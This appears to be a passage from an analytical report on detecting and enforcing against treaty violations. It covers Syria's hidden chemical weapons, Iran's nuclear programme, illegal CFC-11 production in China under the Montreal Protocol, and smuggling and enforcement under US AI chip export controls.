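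Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* recounts that Syria joined under pressure from Russia and the United States and to avoid air strikes. The OPCW verified the destruction of what Syria declared, including 27 production facilities, but Bashar al-Assad's government secretly kept other weapons and went on using chemicals in the civil war.

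The inspectors quickly noticed problems with Syria's declaration. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) lists 26 that they had raised since 2014, of which they had resolved seven. Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW had information pointing to more than 100 others. Assad's officials controlled the sites, the documents and the witnesses, so the inspectors could show that the declaration was wrong but could not find what was missing.

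OPCW inspectors began to find Syria's undeclared chemical weapons after Assad fell in December 2024. By June 2026 the new government had arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). In May 2026, inspectors discovered dozens of undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta. Russia, which had protected Assad, questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame.

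In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014, according to the Syrian state news agency (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) gives the same number. In late November Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*).

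The new government wants to comply but is struggling. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo before the OPCW could deal with them, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. The OPCW has listed the equipment, training and expertise that Syria still lacks. Such technical help could not have produced an honest declaration under Assad, but it may now determine whether inspectors or somebody else gets the remaining weapons.

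Assad's government faced some punishment for cheating. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base after a sarin attack in 2017, and struck again with Britain and France in 2018. In 2017 Russia used its veto to end a joint UN–OPCW investigation that had blamed Syria for chemical attacks. The OPCW's members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021. It was the first time they had done this to any state, but losing a vote mattered very little to a government fighting for survival. They restored the rights in July 2026 (Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026).

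### Iran: exposure, sanctions and bombing

Iran began secret research on enrichment in 1985, during its war with Iraq, and bought centrifuge designs from Khan's network two years later. Inspectors saw only what Iran declared. An exiled opposition group exposed the secret work in 2002, according to Wasil and colleagues.

The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and referred it to the Security Council in February 2006, according to Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution*. The UN first imposed sanctions that December, more than four years after the exposure. Later American and European sanctions cut Iran's oil exports by roughly half, so the programme cost Iran far more than its laboratories and centrifuges. Sanctions also helped bring about the 2015 nuclear deal, which the United States left in 2018.

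Inspectors took even longer to reach a conclusion about the weapons work. In May 2025 the IAEA found that three sites had belonged to an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s (Reuters, 2025, *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material*). Iran replied that it had found signs that sabotage had contaminated the sites.

Inspectors knew much more about Iran's declared uranium. They had verified 98% of the country's near-weapons-grade stock before Israel and the United States attacked in June 2025, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The Agency's head told the Associated Press that the whole stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further (*Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026).

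The attacks also prevented an inspection. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the Agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day. They still do not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material. Diplomats think it is in a tunnel complex that the attackers bombed, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had stored some of its enriched uranium in the same complex, and satellite images from early 2026 showed regular traffic around an entrance.

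In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures for new inspections, and inspectors briefly seemed likely to regain access. Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the Board adopted a resolution demanding information about the uranium. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, killing Iran's Supreme Leader, and inspectors stopped all their work in the country. Since then they have returned only to the Bushehr power plant.

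Iran says it can't discuss inspections while the American president is threatening to bomb its nuclear sites. It has also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme, and insists that the IAEA keep what it learns confidential. These are real concerns, because an inspector's report on where Iran's uranium is could help an attacker choose targets. But a government that wanted to hide the uranium would give the same reasons. Iran has also kept inspectors out of ten other declared facilities that the 2025 attacks did not damage.

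In November 2026, four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning, as Murphy reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). By then, almost a year and a half had passed since anyone outside Iran could account for the stock.

The bombing destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be running, which must have reduced Iran's ability to make more enriched uranium. But the attackers also lost reliable information about the enriched uranium Iran already had. Whether the bombing was worth that loss depends on whether Iran can recover the uranium and has another place to enrich it. Inspectors could have helped to establish both.

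### Failed detection and failed response

Harsher penalties would have achieved little in Iraq before 1991 or Iran before 2002 unless they had deterred the programmes from the start, because other governments did not know enough to impose them. Those cases are the best argument for wider access for inspectors and better intelligence. The Soviet case after 1989 and the Syrian case after 2014 support a different remedy, because more inspectors would not have made Britain and the United States confront Gorbachev publicly, or removed Russia's veto.

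North Korea shows how little detection can achieve by itself. Inspectors found signs that the country had undeclared plutonium, and fourteen years later it tested a bomb. In between, it accepted a freeze on plutonium production in exchange for aid, secretly pursued enrichment, and left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Intelligence services watched the Khan network for several years before acting, so that they could identify more of its members. The delay helped them dismantle much of the network at once, but Libya received warhead drawings in the meantime. An intelligence service can wait like this when the buyer is years away from a weapon. If it has only a few months to respond, it has to act on what it knows and accept that some suppliers will escape.

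A weak response can also make detection harder. A government that reveals a hidden site risks exposing its source, and it has less reason to take that risk if it expects the Security Council to do nothing. A forceful response can have the same effect, as in Iran, where it ended most of the monitoring.

### Programmes that nobody found

All five programmes were discovered, so they are no guide to how many others stayed secret. They are also unlikely to be typical. Iraq lost a war, the Soviet and Syrian governments fell, and Libya bought from a network that spies had penetrated. A small programme in a stable, closed country, using its own suppliers, would be much harder to discover. The average time to exposure in the table therefore probably understates how long a secret programme can last.

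Baker reads the nuclear record more optimistically. The strongest widely used system in each of three areas has had "zero known major failures": IAEA inspections under the Additional Protocol, American–Russian missile inspections, and the sensors that detect nuclear tests. Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations under each system, all of them detected. Older safeguards missed secret sites, but in each case the state abandoned its programme, or others discovered it, before the state had a bomb.

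A few attempts are not much evidence of how well a system detects violations. A system that catches only half of all violations would still have a one in eight chance of catching three out of three. The reasoning also risks being circular, because attempts that nobody detects aren't counted.

The reasoning is not entirely circular, because defectors, wars and revolutions can expose a violation that inspectors missed. If the strongest systems had missed three programmes, and each had a 60% chance of being exposed in some other way by now, the chance that all three would still be secret would be 0.4³, or about 6%. If the systems had missed only one, it would be 40%. The clean record is good evidence against many hidden programmes, but weak evidence against a single one. The 60% figure may be too high, since the Protocol has been widely in force for only about twenty years and some of these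 programmes stayed hidden for nearly that long.

One Iranian site makes the record look weaker. The IAEA concluded that Iran had kept nuclear material or equipment from its old weapons programme at Turquzabad, a warehouse site in Tehran, from 2009 to 2018, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025). Iran was applying the Additional Protocol for the last two of those years. Inspectors took samples at the site only after Israel had publicly identified it, and they do not know where the contents went. The case shows that inspectors with the Protocol's powers can miss a site in a capital city until someone else identifies it, though Baker could reasonably reply that storing the remains of an old programme is not a major violation.

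States that accept strict inspections tend to have less to hide, which makes the strongest inspection systems look more effective than they are. The same selection effect complicates the statistical studies.

Even so, nuclear inspectors' good record may be real, because nuclear weapons programmes are physically easier to detect. A bomb programme needs uranium or plutonium, producing either takes specialised plants, and tiny particles of the material can remain for decades. Biological weapons programmes need much less space and can use ordinary laboratory equipment. The United States still accuses Russia of running an offensive biological weapons programme, which Russia denies, and no inspectorate can find out who is right.

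## Illegal CFC-11 production under the Montreal Protocol

Governments ordered or ran all five of those weapons programmes, but private firms in China committed the most serious known violation of the Montreal Protocol. They secretly made and used CFC-11, a banned gas, after their government had closed the legal factories. Every country has joined the Protocol, and its members had until then reported almost perfect compliance.

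CFC-11 is a gas used to form the bubbles in insulating foam. It slowly escapes from the foam and destroys ozone high in the atmosphere. Richer countries had to stop making it by 1996, and developing countries, including China, by 2010.

### Trade bans, subsidies and a buyout

The Protocol gives governments strong economic reasons to join. Article 4, reprinted in the UN Environment Programme's *Handbook for the International Treaties for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, bars members from trading CFCs with non-members and from importing refrigerators and other products containing CFCs from them. Each new member closed another market to the countries still outside, which is why Barrett treats the Protocol as a model of how a treaty can deter free-riding. South Korea, a large exporter of electronics and cars, joined in 1992, and many accounts of the treaty attribute its decision to the trade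 ban.

The trade ban is less useful against a country that has already joined. Members can suspend a violator's trading rights, but they first have to agree that it has broken the rules. Once everyone has banned CFCs, very little legal trade in them remains to cut off, although members could still restrict trade in the substitutes.

Poorer members have an extra 10 to 15 years to phase out each group of chemicals. The Multilateral Fund, which dates from 1991, helps them pay for the switch, covering costs such as new equipment for a refrigerator factory. Seven richer and seven poorer countries sit on its executive committee, and a contested decision needs a majority of each group. According to a UN release republished by Pick-upau (2013), a Brazilian environmental group, the Fund had by 2013 approved about $3 billion for projects to eliminate 460,000 tonnes of chemicals, weighted by the damage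 they do to ozone. That is about $6,500 per weighted tonne.

China has received the largest share. UNEP records that the Fund had approved $623 million for it by 2005. According to Pick-upau's *A contribution to avert a global health catastrophe* (2007), China closed five of its last six factories for CFCs and halons (related chemicals used in fire extinguishers) on 1 July 2007, two and a half years ahead of the deadline.

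Russia could not use the Protocol's Multilateral Fund because the treaty classed it as a developed country. In 1995 it told the other members that it could not stop making CFCs on time. Some of its output was reaching smugglers in the West, where legal CFCs had become scarce and expensive. The other members restricted Russia's exports and offered help. In 1998 ten donor governments, working through the World Bank, agreed to pay the Russian producers to close, and production stopped by the end of 2000. The buyout cost a few tens of millions of dollars, probably less than continued border searches for smuggled CFCs would have cost.

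Russia had only seven of these plants, all at known locations. A buyout would do less to stop a workshop that can reopen in another village. Firms can also take advantage of the payments. Yang (2024), in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*, recalls that a UN scheme that gave chemical producers carbon credits for burning HFC-23, a waste gas, encouraged them to make more of it to burn.

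### Why foam makers went back to CFC-11

In 2012 China tightened its energy-efficiency and fire standards for buildings, which increased demand for insulating foam. The next year it began to phase out HCFC-141b, the less harmful chemical that had replaced CFC-11 in most Chinese foam, because the Protocol restricts it too. The price of HCFC-141b rose, and the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, suspected that these changes had led foam makers to return to CFC-11, according to Yang. A New York Times investigation, republished by Pulse as *In a high-stakes environmental whodunit, many clues point to china*, reports that Shao Changying, an environment official in Shandong province, gave a similar explanation.

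Some firms had started earlier. One Shandong plant made 1,102 tonnes of CFC-11 between November 2011 and October 2012, according to Caixin's *In Depth* (2019). A court found that the plant had also dumped toxic waste, which killed the fish at nearby farms.

A typical foam maker saved little by using CFC-11 instead of HCFC-141b. One company told EIA that HCFC-141b cost about 1,000 yuan ($150) a tonne more. China had about 3,500 small and medium-sized firms making rigid foam, according to PlasticsToday's *Surge in atmospheric CFC-11 levels points to illegal Chinese use* (2018). If they had shared the yearly quota of just over 60,000 tonnes of HCFC-141b equally, each would have used about 17 tonnes and could have saved about $2,500 a year by switching to CFC-11. Fines ranged from 5,000 yuan to 1 million, according to Cooling Post's *CFC11 in China a "massive crime"*.

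Under the deterrence condition in the inspection models, the largest fine would deter such a firm if the firm had a 2% chance of being caught, while the smallest would require a 77% chance. In practice, the risk seems to have been very low. Shao wrote that only a few suspects had received the punishment they deserved. Zhang Wenbo, who owned a refrigerator factory in Shandong and had used CFC-11, told the New York Times, "Nobody came to check what we were using."

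### How scientists detected the emissions

The Protocol relies mainly on the production and trade figures that governments report, and it has no inspectors comparable to those of the IAEA or the OPCW. The reported figures showed almost no CFC-11 production after 2006, but scientists found the violation by sampling the air.

CFC-11 is well suited to atmospheric monitoring because it has no natural source and stays in the air for more than fifty years, long enough to spread around the world. About a dozen remote stations can therefore measure the global total without permission from the countries that emit it. Research agencies were already paying for these stations to study the atmosphere, so the monitoring cost the treaty's members almost nothing.

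Around 2016 the atmosphere held about 5.2 million tonnes of CFC-11. The gas has an average lifetime of 57.5 years, so about 91,000 tonnes should have broken down each year. But the amount in the atmosphere was falling by only about 23,000 tonnes a year, so emissions must have been adding about 68,000 tonnes a year.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) used a fuller version of this calculation in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*. They estimated that emissions averaged 54,000 tonnes a year from 2002 to 2012 and 67,000 from 2014 to 2016, an increase of 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year. Leaks from old foam and equipment explain why emissions had not reached zero, but those leaks should have been declining.

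Slower destruction of CFC-11 in the upper atmosphere would also have made its concentration fall more slowly. To test this explanation, Montzka and colleagues compared the two hemispheres. Most industry is in the north, and air mixes slowly across the equator, so new emissions raise northern concentrations first. The difference in concentration between north and south had grown by 50%. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had also begun to rise and fall with other industrial gases from East Asia, which it had not done before 2013.

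This is strong evidence of new emissions, but weaker evidence of their size. In more detailed simulations, changes in atmospheric circulation accounted for up to half of the apparent increase. Montzka and colleagues thought faster leakage from old products was an improbable explanation, since the share of the gas escaping each year would have had to double in fifteen years.

Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, then narrowed down the source using stations on Jeju Island in South Korea and Hateruma Island in Japan, where CFC-11 levels jump when the wind brings polluted air from nearby industrial regions. These jumps had become larger since 2013. Four models of how the weather had carried the gas all placed the source in eastern China, mainly in the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions there were 7,000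 ± 3,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which accounted for at least 40–60% of the global increase.

Air sampling has limits as a way to enforce a ban. It could not identify a factory, and the output of a single plant making 1,100 tonnes a year would have fallen within the margin of error of the global estimate. It also detects CFC-11 only after the gas escapes, and most of the CFC-11 in foam stays there for years.

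The 2018 paper appeared about five years after emissions first rose. That was soon enough to prevent most of the damage, because ozone depletion is gradual. Scientists expected the new emissions to delay the ozone layer's recovery by about a decade if they continued. Detection that took five years would come far too late to stop a state that was months away from a nuclear weapon.

### From a region to particular firms

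EIA began looking for the firms as soon as the 2018 paper appeared. Its researchers posed as buyers and contacted 25 Chinese companies that made foam or its ingredients. Of the 21 that replied, 18 said they used CFC-11. EIA concluded in *Blowing It* (2018) that the practice was common across the industry and could explain most of the new emissions. Laboratory tests later found CFC-11 in foam samples from three of the companies.

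The tests show that at least some of the companies were telling the truth, but not how common the practice was. EIA had not chosen the companies at random, and a dealer has a reason to tell a potential customer that everyone else is buying. EIA nevertheless used the companies' claims to estimate China's emissions at between 10,300 and 12,200 tonnes a year.

China at first rejected the group's findings. At a July 2018 meeting of the treaty's members, its delegate denounced them as "baseless accusations" against a fellow party. By then, investigators had followed up on 19 companies that EIA had named. They had found no evidence against nine, were waiting for test results from one, and were still investigating the other nine.

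Other members pressed for action. Samoa's delegate warned that violations by large producers would waste the efforts of small island states. Japan's delegate said it might be hard to keep supporting the Multilateral Fund at the same level if recipient countries were still producing CFCs.

Between August and October, Chinese officials inspected 1,172 companies. They found products containing CFC-11 at ten of them and also found two production sites with 29.9 tonnes of the gas. In November China told the other members that it had an "extremely weak" system for monitoring ozone-depleting substances.

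### The gap between seizures and emissions

The amounts that officials found were tiny compared with what the air measurements implied.

| | Tonnes of CFC-11 |
|---|---|
| Destroyed by Chinese authorities, 2010 to mid-2018 | 84 |
| Found at two production sites, August–October 2018 | 29.9 |
| Made by one Shandong plant in less than a year, 2011–2012 | 1,102 |
| Extra emissions from eastern China, per year, 2014–2017 | About 7,000 |
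| Extra emissions worldwide, per year, 2014–2016 | About 13,000 |

Seizures are a poor measure of production because they include only what is on site when officials arrive. The Shandong plant made more than three tonnes a day, so the 29.9 tonnes seized would be about nine days' output at that rate. The 2018 inspections also came after months of publicity, which gave firms time to sell or hide their stocks. This may be one reason officials found CFC-11 at fewer than 1% of the companies they inspected, even though 18 of the 21 that spoke to EIA admitted using it.

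Hu Jianxin, a Peking University professor who advises policymakers, raised a more serious objection. If foam releases only a tenth of its CFC-11 at first, extra emissions of 7,000 tonnes a year would mean firms were using about 70,000 tonnes. That is more than China's quota of the legal substitute, and Hu asked who could be buying so much.

The amount of illegal production behind the emissions depends on how firms used the CFC-11. Some foams, especially those that builders spray onto walls, release much more of it at the start. Industry estimates suggest that between 20% and 55% can escape while firms are making the gas and the foam. On those figures, 7,000 tonnes of emissions would require about 13,000 to 34,000 tonnes of production, or 12 to 31 plants like the one in Shandong. Officials there said in 2015 that they had closed 15 illegal makers of CFC-11 and a similar chemical in two years,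 so these numbers are plausible.

### How much came from old products

Some of the extra gas may have come from foam and equipment that firms had made legally before the ban. In *Banked CFC-11 contributes to an unforeseen emission rise* (2025), Liu, Duan and colleagues estimated how much was escaping from these products. They followed the gas through use, demolition and landfill, and let product lifespans vary, whereas earlier models often assumed that all products of a given type lasted equally long.

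Their model puts global CFC-11 emissions in 2014–2018 at 43,000 tonnes a year, with a range of 26,000 to 56,000, even without illegal production. Air measurements for the same years imply about 69,000, plus or minus 10,000. The top of the model's range is just below the bottom of the measured range. In China, emissions from old products rose from 8,000 to 11,000 tonnes a year, partly because many refrigerators were being scrapped.

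Old products could therefore explain some of the increase, but they explain much less of the decline that followed. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen by about 10,000 tonnes a year from their 2014–2017 level. Old refrigerators keep leaking after a government crackdown begins, and in Liu and colleagues' model, emissions from old products in all of China fell by only about 1,000 tonnes between 2017 and 2019.

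Liu and colleagues accept that some firms were producing CFC-11 illegally. Their middle scenario assumes 25,000 tonnes a year worldwide. They consider much larger amounts less plausible, partly because Chinese inspectors found no sign of large-scale use. Finding nothing is weak evidence if firms knew about the inspections in advance.

### What local officials knew

In 2016, two years before the air measurements became public, Shandong's environment office described "quite vigorous illegal production" of CFC-11. Provincial officials had shut down plants, but other firms continued to produce the gas.

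There is some evidence that local officials protected the firms. One company told EIA's researchers that local officers phoned to warn it before the city's environmental bureau ran a check, and that its workers then hid. Another factory kept a stock of the legal chemical "just for show" during inspections. Ge Changqing, a manager at a legitimate chemical company, told the New York Times that local governments "turn a blind eye" because there was money to be made.

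None of these accounts documents a bribe. A town may protect a factory for its jobs and taxes even if no official takes money, especially when the damage to the ozone layer is spread across the world. Higher pay for local inspectors would not remove that motive. Sending inspectors from another province without telling the local office would make it harder for local officials to warn the factory, whatever their motive.

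Even honest officials would have struggled to find the gas. Yang explains that China closely supervised about 50 licensed chemical producers but could not afford to watch thousands of foam makers as closely. Suppliers mixed the CFC-11 into another foam ingredient, so officials had to test the mixture to find it. They had no equipment or procedure for this because nobody expected the gas to return. The law was also unclear. It punished production without a quota permit, but the environment ministry did not clarify until September 2019 that this included chemicals that no longer had quotas.

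### Why emissions fell

Global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000, close to their level before the increase. Emissions from eastern China also returned to their earlier level. Both changes came before the pandemic, so the economic slowdown it caused does not explain them.

China's crackdown is the most likely cause, but it had begun before the scandal. Emissions of two other gases that can escape from CFC-11 production fell a year or two before those of CFC-11, which suggests that production was already declining in 2017 and 2018. Zhang recalled that officials first told factories in 2017 about the damage to the atmosphere. In January 2018 the government tightened its controls on carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11. The 2018 paper and EIA's investigation probably sped up a campaign that some officials had already started.

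China's response fits the managerial view that governments usually correct a violation once others expose it, although Japan's remark about the Fund was also a mild threat. The central government had little reason to resist, since it gained almost nothing from cheaper foam and risked its reputation and its funding. Closing a secret weapons programme of its own would have been harder, because it would have had to give up whatever it wanted from the programme.

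Eastern China accounted for only about 60% of the global fall in CFC-11 emissions, with a wide margin of error. Some of the rest probably came from other places where firms had been making or using the gas. Several Chinese companies told EIA that they exported foam ingredients containing it, but nobody has traced the remaining emissions to a particular country.

Stopping production also leaves the gas in foam already sold. The illegal production may have added up to 112,000 tonnes of CFC-11 to buildings and appliances in eastern China, and this gas will leak out for decades.

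### Reforms and missing stations

China inspected foam makers across the country again in the summer of 2019, this time giving officials portable detectors. It opened a hotline with rewards for reporting violations, installed monitoring for carbon tetrachloride, and published standard methods for finding banned gases in industrial chemicals. In 2024 it substantially raised the penalties. It has invited EIA to official events to discuss enforcement, though it had denounced the group in 2018. Yang thinks China still needs a stronger domestic monitoring network.

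Air monitoring has large gaps. Some of the scientists who traced the emissions wrote in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced ‘mystery emissions’ of CFCs back to eastern China* that they were lucky, because the stations in South Korea and Japan could not have identified the source if the factories had been a few hundred kilometres farther west or south. The scientists also could not have traced similar emissions from India, Russia, South America or most of Africa.

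The treaty's members asked their scientific panel in 2019 to identify the gaps. In 2024 they approved $400,000 to assess possible sites for new stations, about what the Multilateral Fund approved on an average day between 1991 and 2013. They have also discussed strengthening the licensing system to make illegal production and trade easier to detect.

Unexpectedly high emissions of HFC-23, the waste gas from the carbon-credit scheme, are the protocol's next test. Scientists have reported them since 2022, and other countries again suspect China. Members agreed on a decision about these emissions in 2024, after the United States and China each submitted a draft.

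## Smuggling and enforcement under the AI chip export controls

China had promised to give up CFC-11 but has made no such commitment on AI chips. The rules meant to keep the most powerful chips out of China are American law. The Chinese government opposes them, and the United States needs other governments' help to enforce them abroad.

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022 to limit the computing power that Chinese companies could use for frontier AI. It has expanded the controls "in fits and starts" since then, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips, but factories in Taiwan make them, so the controls also cover chips made abroad with American technology.

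The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues export licences and investigates violations. It also keeps the Entity List, which names companies that suppliers can't sell to without a licence. BIS officers can't search a foreign warehouse without the host government's cooperation. The bureau's *Annual Report to Congress* acknowledges that some partners' controls still differ from American ones, especially on chipmaking machines.

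### A small bureau with a worldwide job

Congress gave BIS $235 million for fiscal year 2026, and the bureau has asked for $450 million for 2027, according to *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026). About half of the 2026 money goes to its enforcement unit.

| | 2025 | 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $87 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 12 | 25 | 65 |

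The figures for 2026 and 2027 come from *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), in which Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the unit's 299 positions were "spread too thin". Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) gives the number of officers abroad in mid-2025. The unit polices all dual-use exports, from drones to machine tools, so only part of this money goes towards chips.

In fiscal year 2025, BIS made 1,840 checks on foreign buyers in 73 countries, and officers posted abroad made about 88% of them. If there were 12 such officers all year, each averaged about 135 checks, or more than one every two working days. At that pace, an officer would have little time to count the servers in a large data centre.

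In 2024, BIS selected 174 of almost 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a check after delivery, about one in 10,000, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). Most exports are harmless and BIS picks the riskier ones, so this rate understates the chance that a sensitive shipment is checked.

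The auditors found more worrying problems with follow-up. Of the 642 checks BIS selected over five years, 99 were still open in its records. Officers had never carried out 23 of these, and the other 76 were past their deadlines, half of them by more than a year. In 13 cases, staff had failed to put companies with bad or inconclusive results on a watch list. Managers learned about the backlog only from the audit. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations.

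Checks to stop chip smuggling are useful in the country where the chips were supposed to stay. More checks in China would do little, because the paperwork for a smuggled chip lists a buyer in another country.

BIS may not know how many officers it needs. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the bureau had no long-term workforce plan, even though its funded positions had risen from 403 to 585 over about a decade.

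### How many chips got through

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so the study, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, relied largely on press reports of individual deals. The top of the range is more than twenty times the bottom because reporters hear about only some deals and sellers may exaggerate.

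In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that a rack of eight of Nvidia's B200 chips was selling in China for up to about $489,000, roughly 50% more than in the United States. It estimated that sellers there had sold at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips in three months. The premium suggests that the controls made chips scarce, but that buyers with enough money could still find them.

### Does smuggling pay?

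With the premium known, the deterrence condition from the inspection models can be applied to a real market. At those prices, a smuggler who pays about $326,000 for a rack makes a profit of about $163,000, before paying bribes, shippers and other middlemen. The maximum civil fine is about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the deal, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. Twice the value of this deal is about $652,000.

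| What a smuggler loses if caught | Detection probability needed to deter |
|---|---|
| The profit, the chips and the maximum fine | 14% |
| The profit and the maximum fine | 20% |
| The profit and the chips | 33% |
| Nothing, because the chips have gone and the company has no assets | No probability is enough |

The threat of prison lowers these thresholds for anyone American prosecutors can reach, but an organiser who stays in China risks little more than losing the shipment. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. The three face up to 20 years in prison if convicted.

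The chance of detection is much harder to estimate. At $30,000 a chip, Grunewald and Fist's middle estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips a year implies a trade worth $4.2 billion annually. The $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case would be about 30% of the trade over two years. If smugglers moved 300,000 chips a year, the case would account for 14%. If they moved only 10,000, the trade over those two years would be worth less than the case itself, so either the charges are exaggerated, smuggling grew sharply after 2024, or the bottom of the range is too low.

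These shares are close to the thresholds in the table, so they don't show whether enforcement was strong enough. They probably overstate its strength, because all of the value comes from one case, and a smuggler outside it may have faced much lower odds of being caught. Prosecutors also brought the charges after much of the equipment had allegedly been shipped, when a Chinese buyer could already have been using it. The continued trade may be the best evidence that enforcement was too weak, since smugglers have a strong interest in judging their own risks correctly.

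The condition also omits the buyers. A Chinese AI company that pays the premium has little to fear from American courts, and the chips may be worth far more to it than their price.

### Who pays the fines

BIS imposed about $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. But the largest recent cases concerned technology other than AI chips. Applied Materials agreed in 2026 to pay $252 million over chip-making equipment, and Cadence paid $95 million in 2025 over chip-design software. Cadence's fine made up 88% of that year's administrative penalties.

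Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that new enforcement agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). That may be true when agents pursue large American firms, which have money and a reputation to protect, but it is less likely when they pursue small foreign intermediaries. If Congress judged BIS by its income from fines, agents would have a reason to neglect smugglers who can't pay.

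David Peters, who runs the enforcement unit, thinks the maximum fines are too low to deter violators. By the calculation above, a fine of twice the deal's value would be a substantial threat if smugglers expected to pay it. Raising the maximum would therefore help less than catching more smugglers while they can still pay.

### Megaspeed and the transit countries

Southeast Asia matters to the controls because its data centres buy large numbers of Nvidia chips legally. Governments there want the investment and have no general duty to enforce American law, but they can act under their own laws. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about where the equipment was going. The same year Malaysia, which had no comprehensive export control law when the Khan network was operating, began to require permits for exports of advanced American AI chips.

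The most important case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres and bought Nvidia chips. A joint statement published by the Department of Justice (2026) sets out the official account:

- In 2024 the Commerce Department opened an investigation into possible export violations.
- In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025 Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang.
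- After that, the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation.

A letter from House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) cites a Fortune report that Megaspeed moved $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies, about 60 times the yearly budget of the BIS enforcement unit. Even if the allegation is true, some of the chips may not have been smuggled, because a Chinese company can rent chips over the internet while they stay in Singapore or Malaysia. No charges against Megaspeed were public by the start of December 2026, and the company says it complies with all applicable laws.

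Singapore asked the United States for help with the case in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance", according to *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) from Public Trust Tracker, a website that compiles official statements and press reports. This reverses the usual complaint, which is that transit countries don't cooperate. Even a transit country with capable police can make little progress if the government whose export controls are at issue doesn't share what it knows.

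### The rule of November 2026

Before November 2026, American rules were much clearer about shipping chips to China than about letting Chinese companies use them remotely. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. That May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, arguing that the rule would have stifled the industry and alienated allies. The administration did not issue new controls on remote access until eighteen months later.

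The new rule took effect on 19 November and makes two main changes. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer belongs to a qualifying American company. They also need a licence for any destination if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.

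The threshold for a large amount is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing speed. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, provide that much. Linked data centres count as one. Those that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

Licensing lets inspectors know in advance who should have the chips, so they can compare this with what they find. It also creates more work. BIS handled about 30,500 licence applications in 2025, taking an average of 62 days on each, and it now has to examine sales to five more countries although Congress has not yet decided on the larger budget. Data centre owners may also struggle to establish who ultimately controls a customer.

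The rule may also affect earlier deals. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's position on whether some past remote access was legal "contestable". If courts reject that position, some of what the press has called diversion will have been legal. Beijing has called the new controls "economic coercion", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

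In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security said that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. This is a striking statement from a bureau about a rule in its own field, and it came during a scandal over the Commerce Department's handling of Megaspeed.

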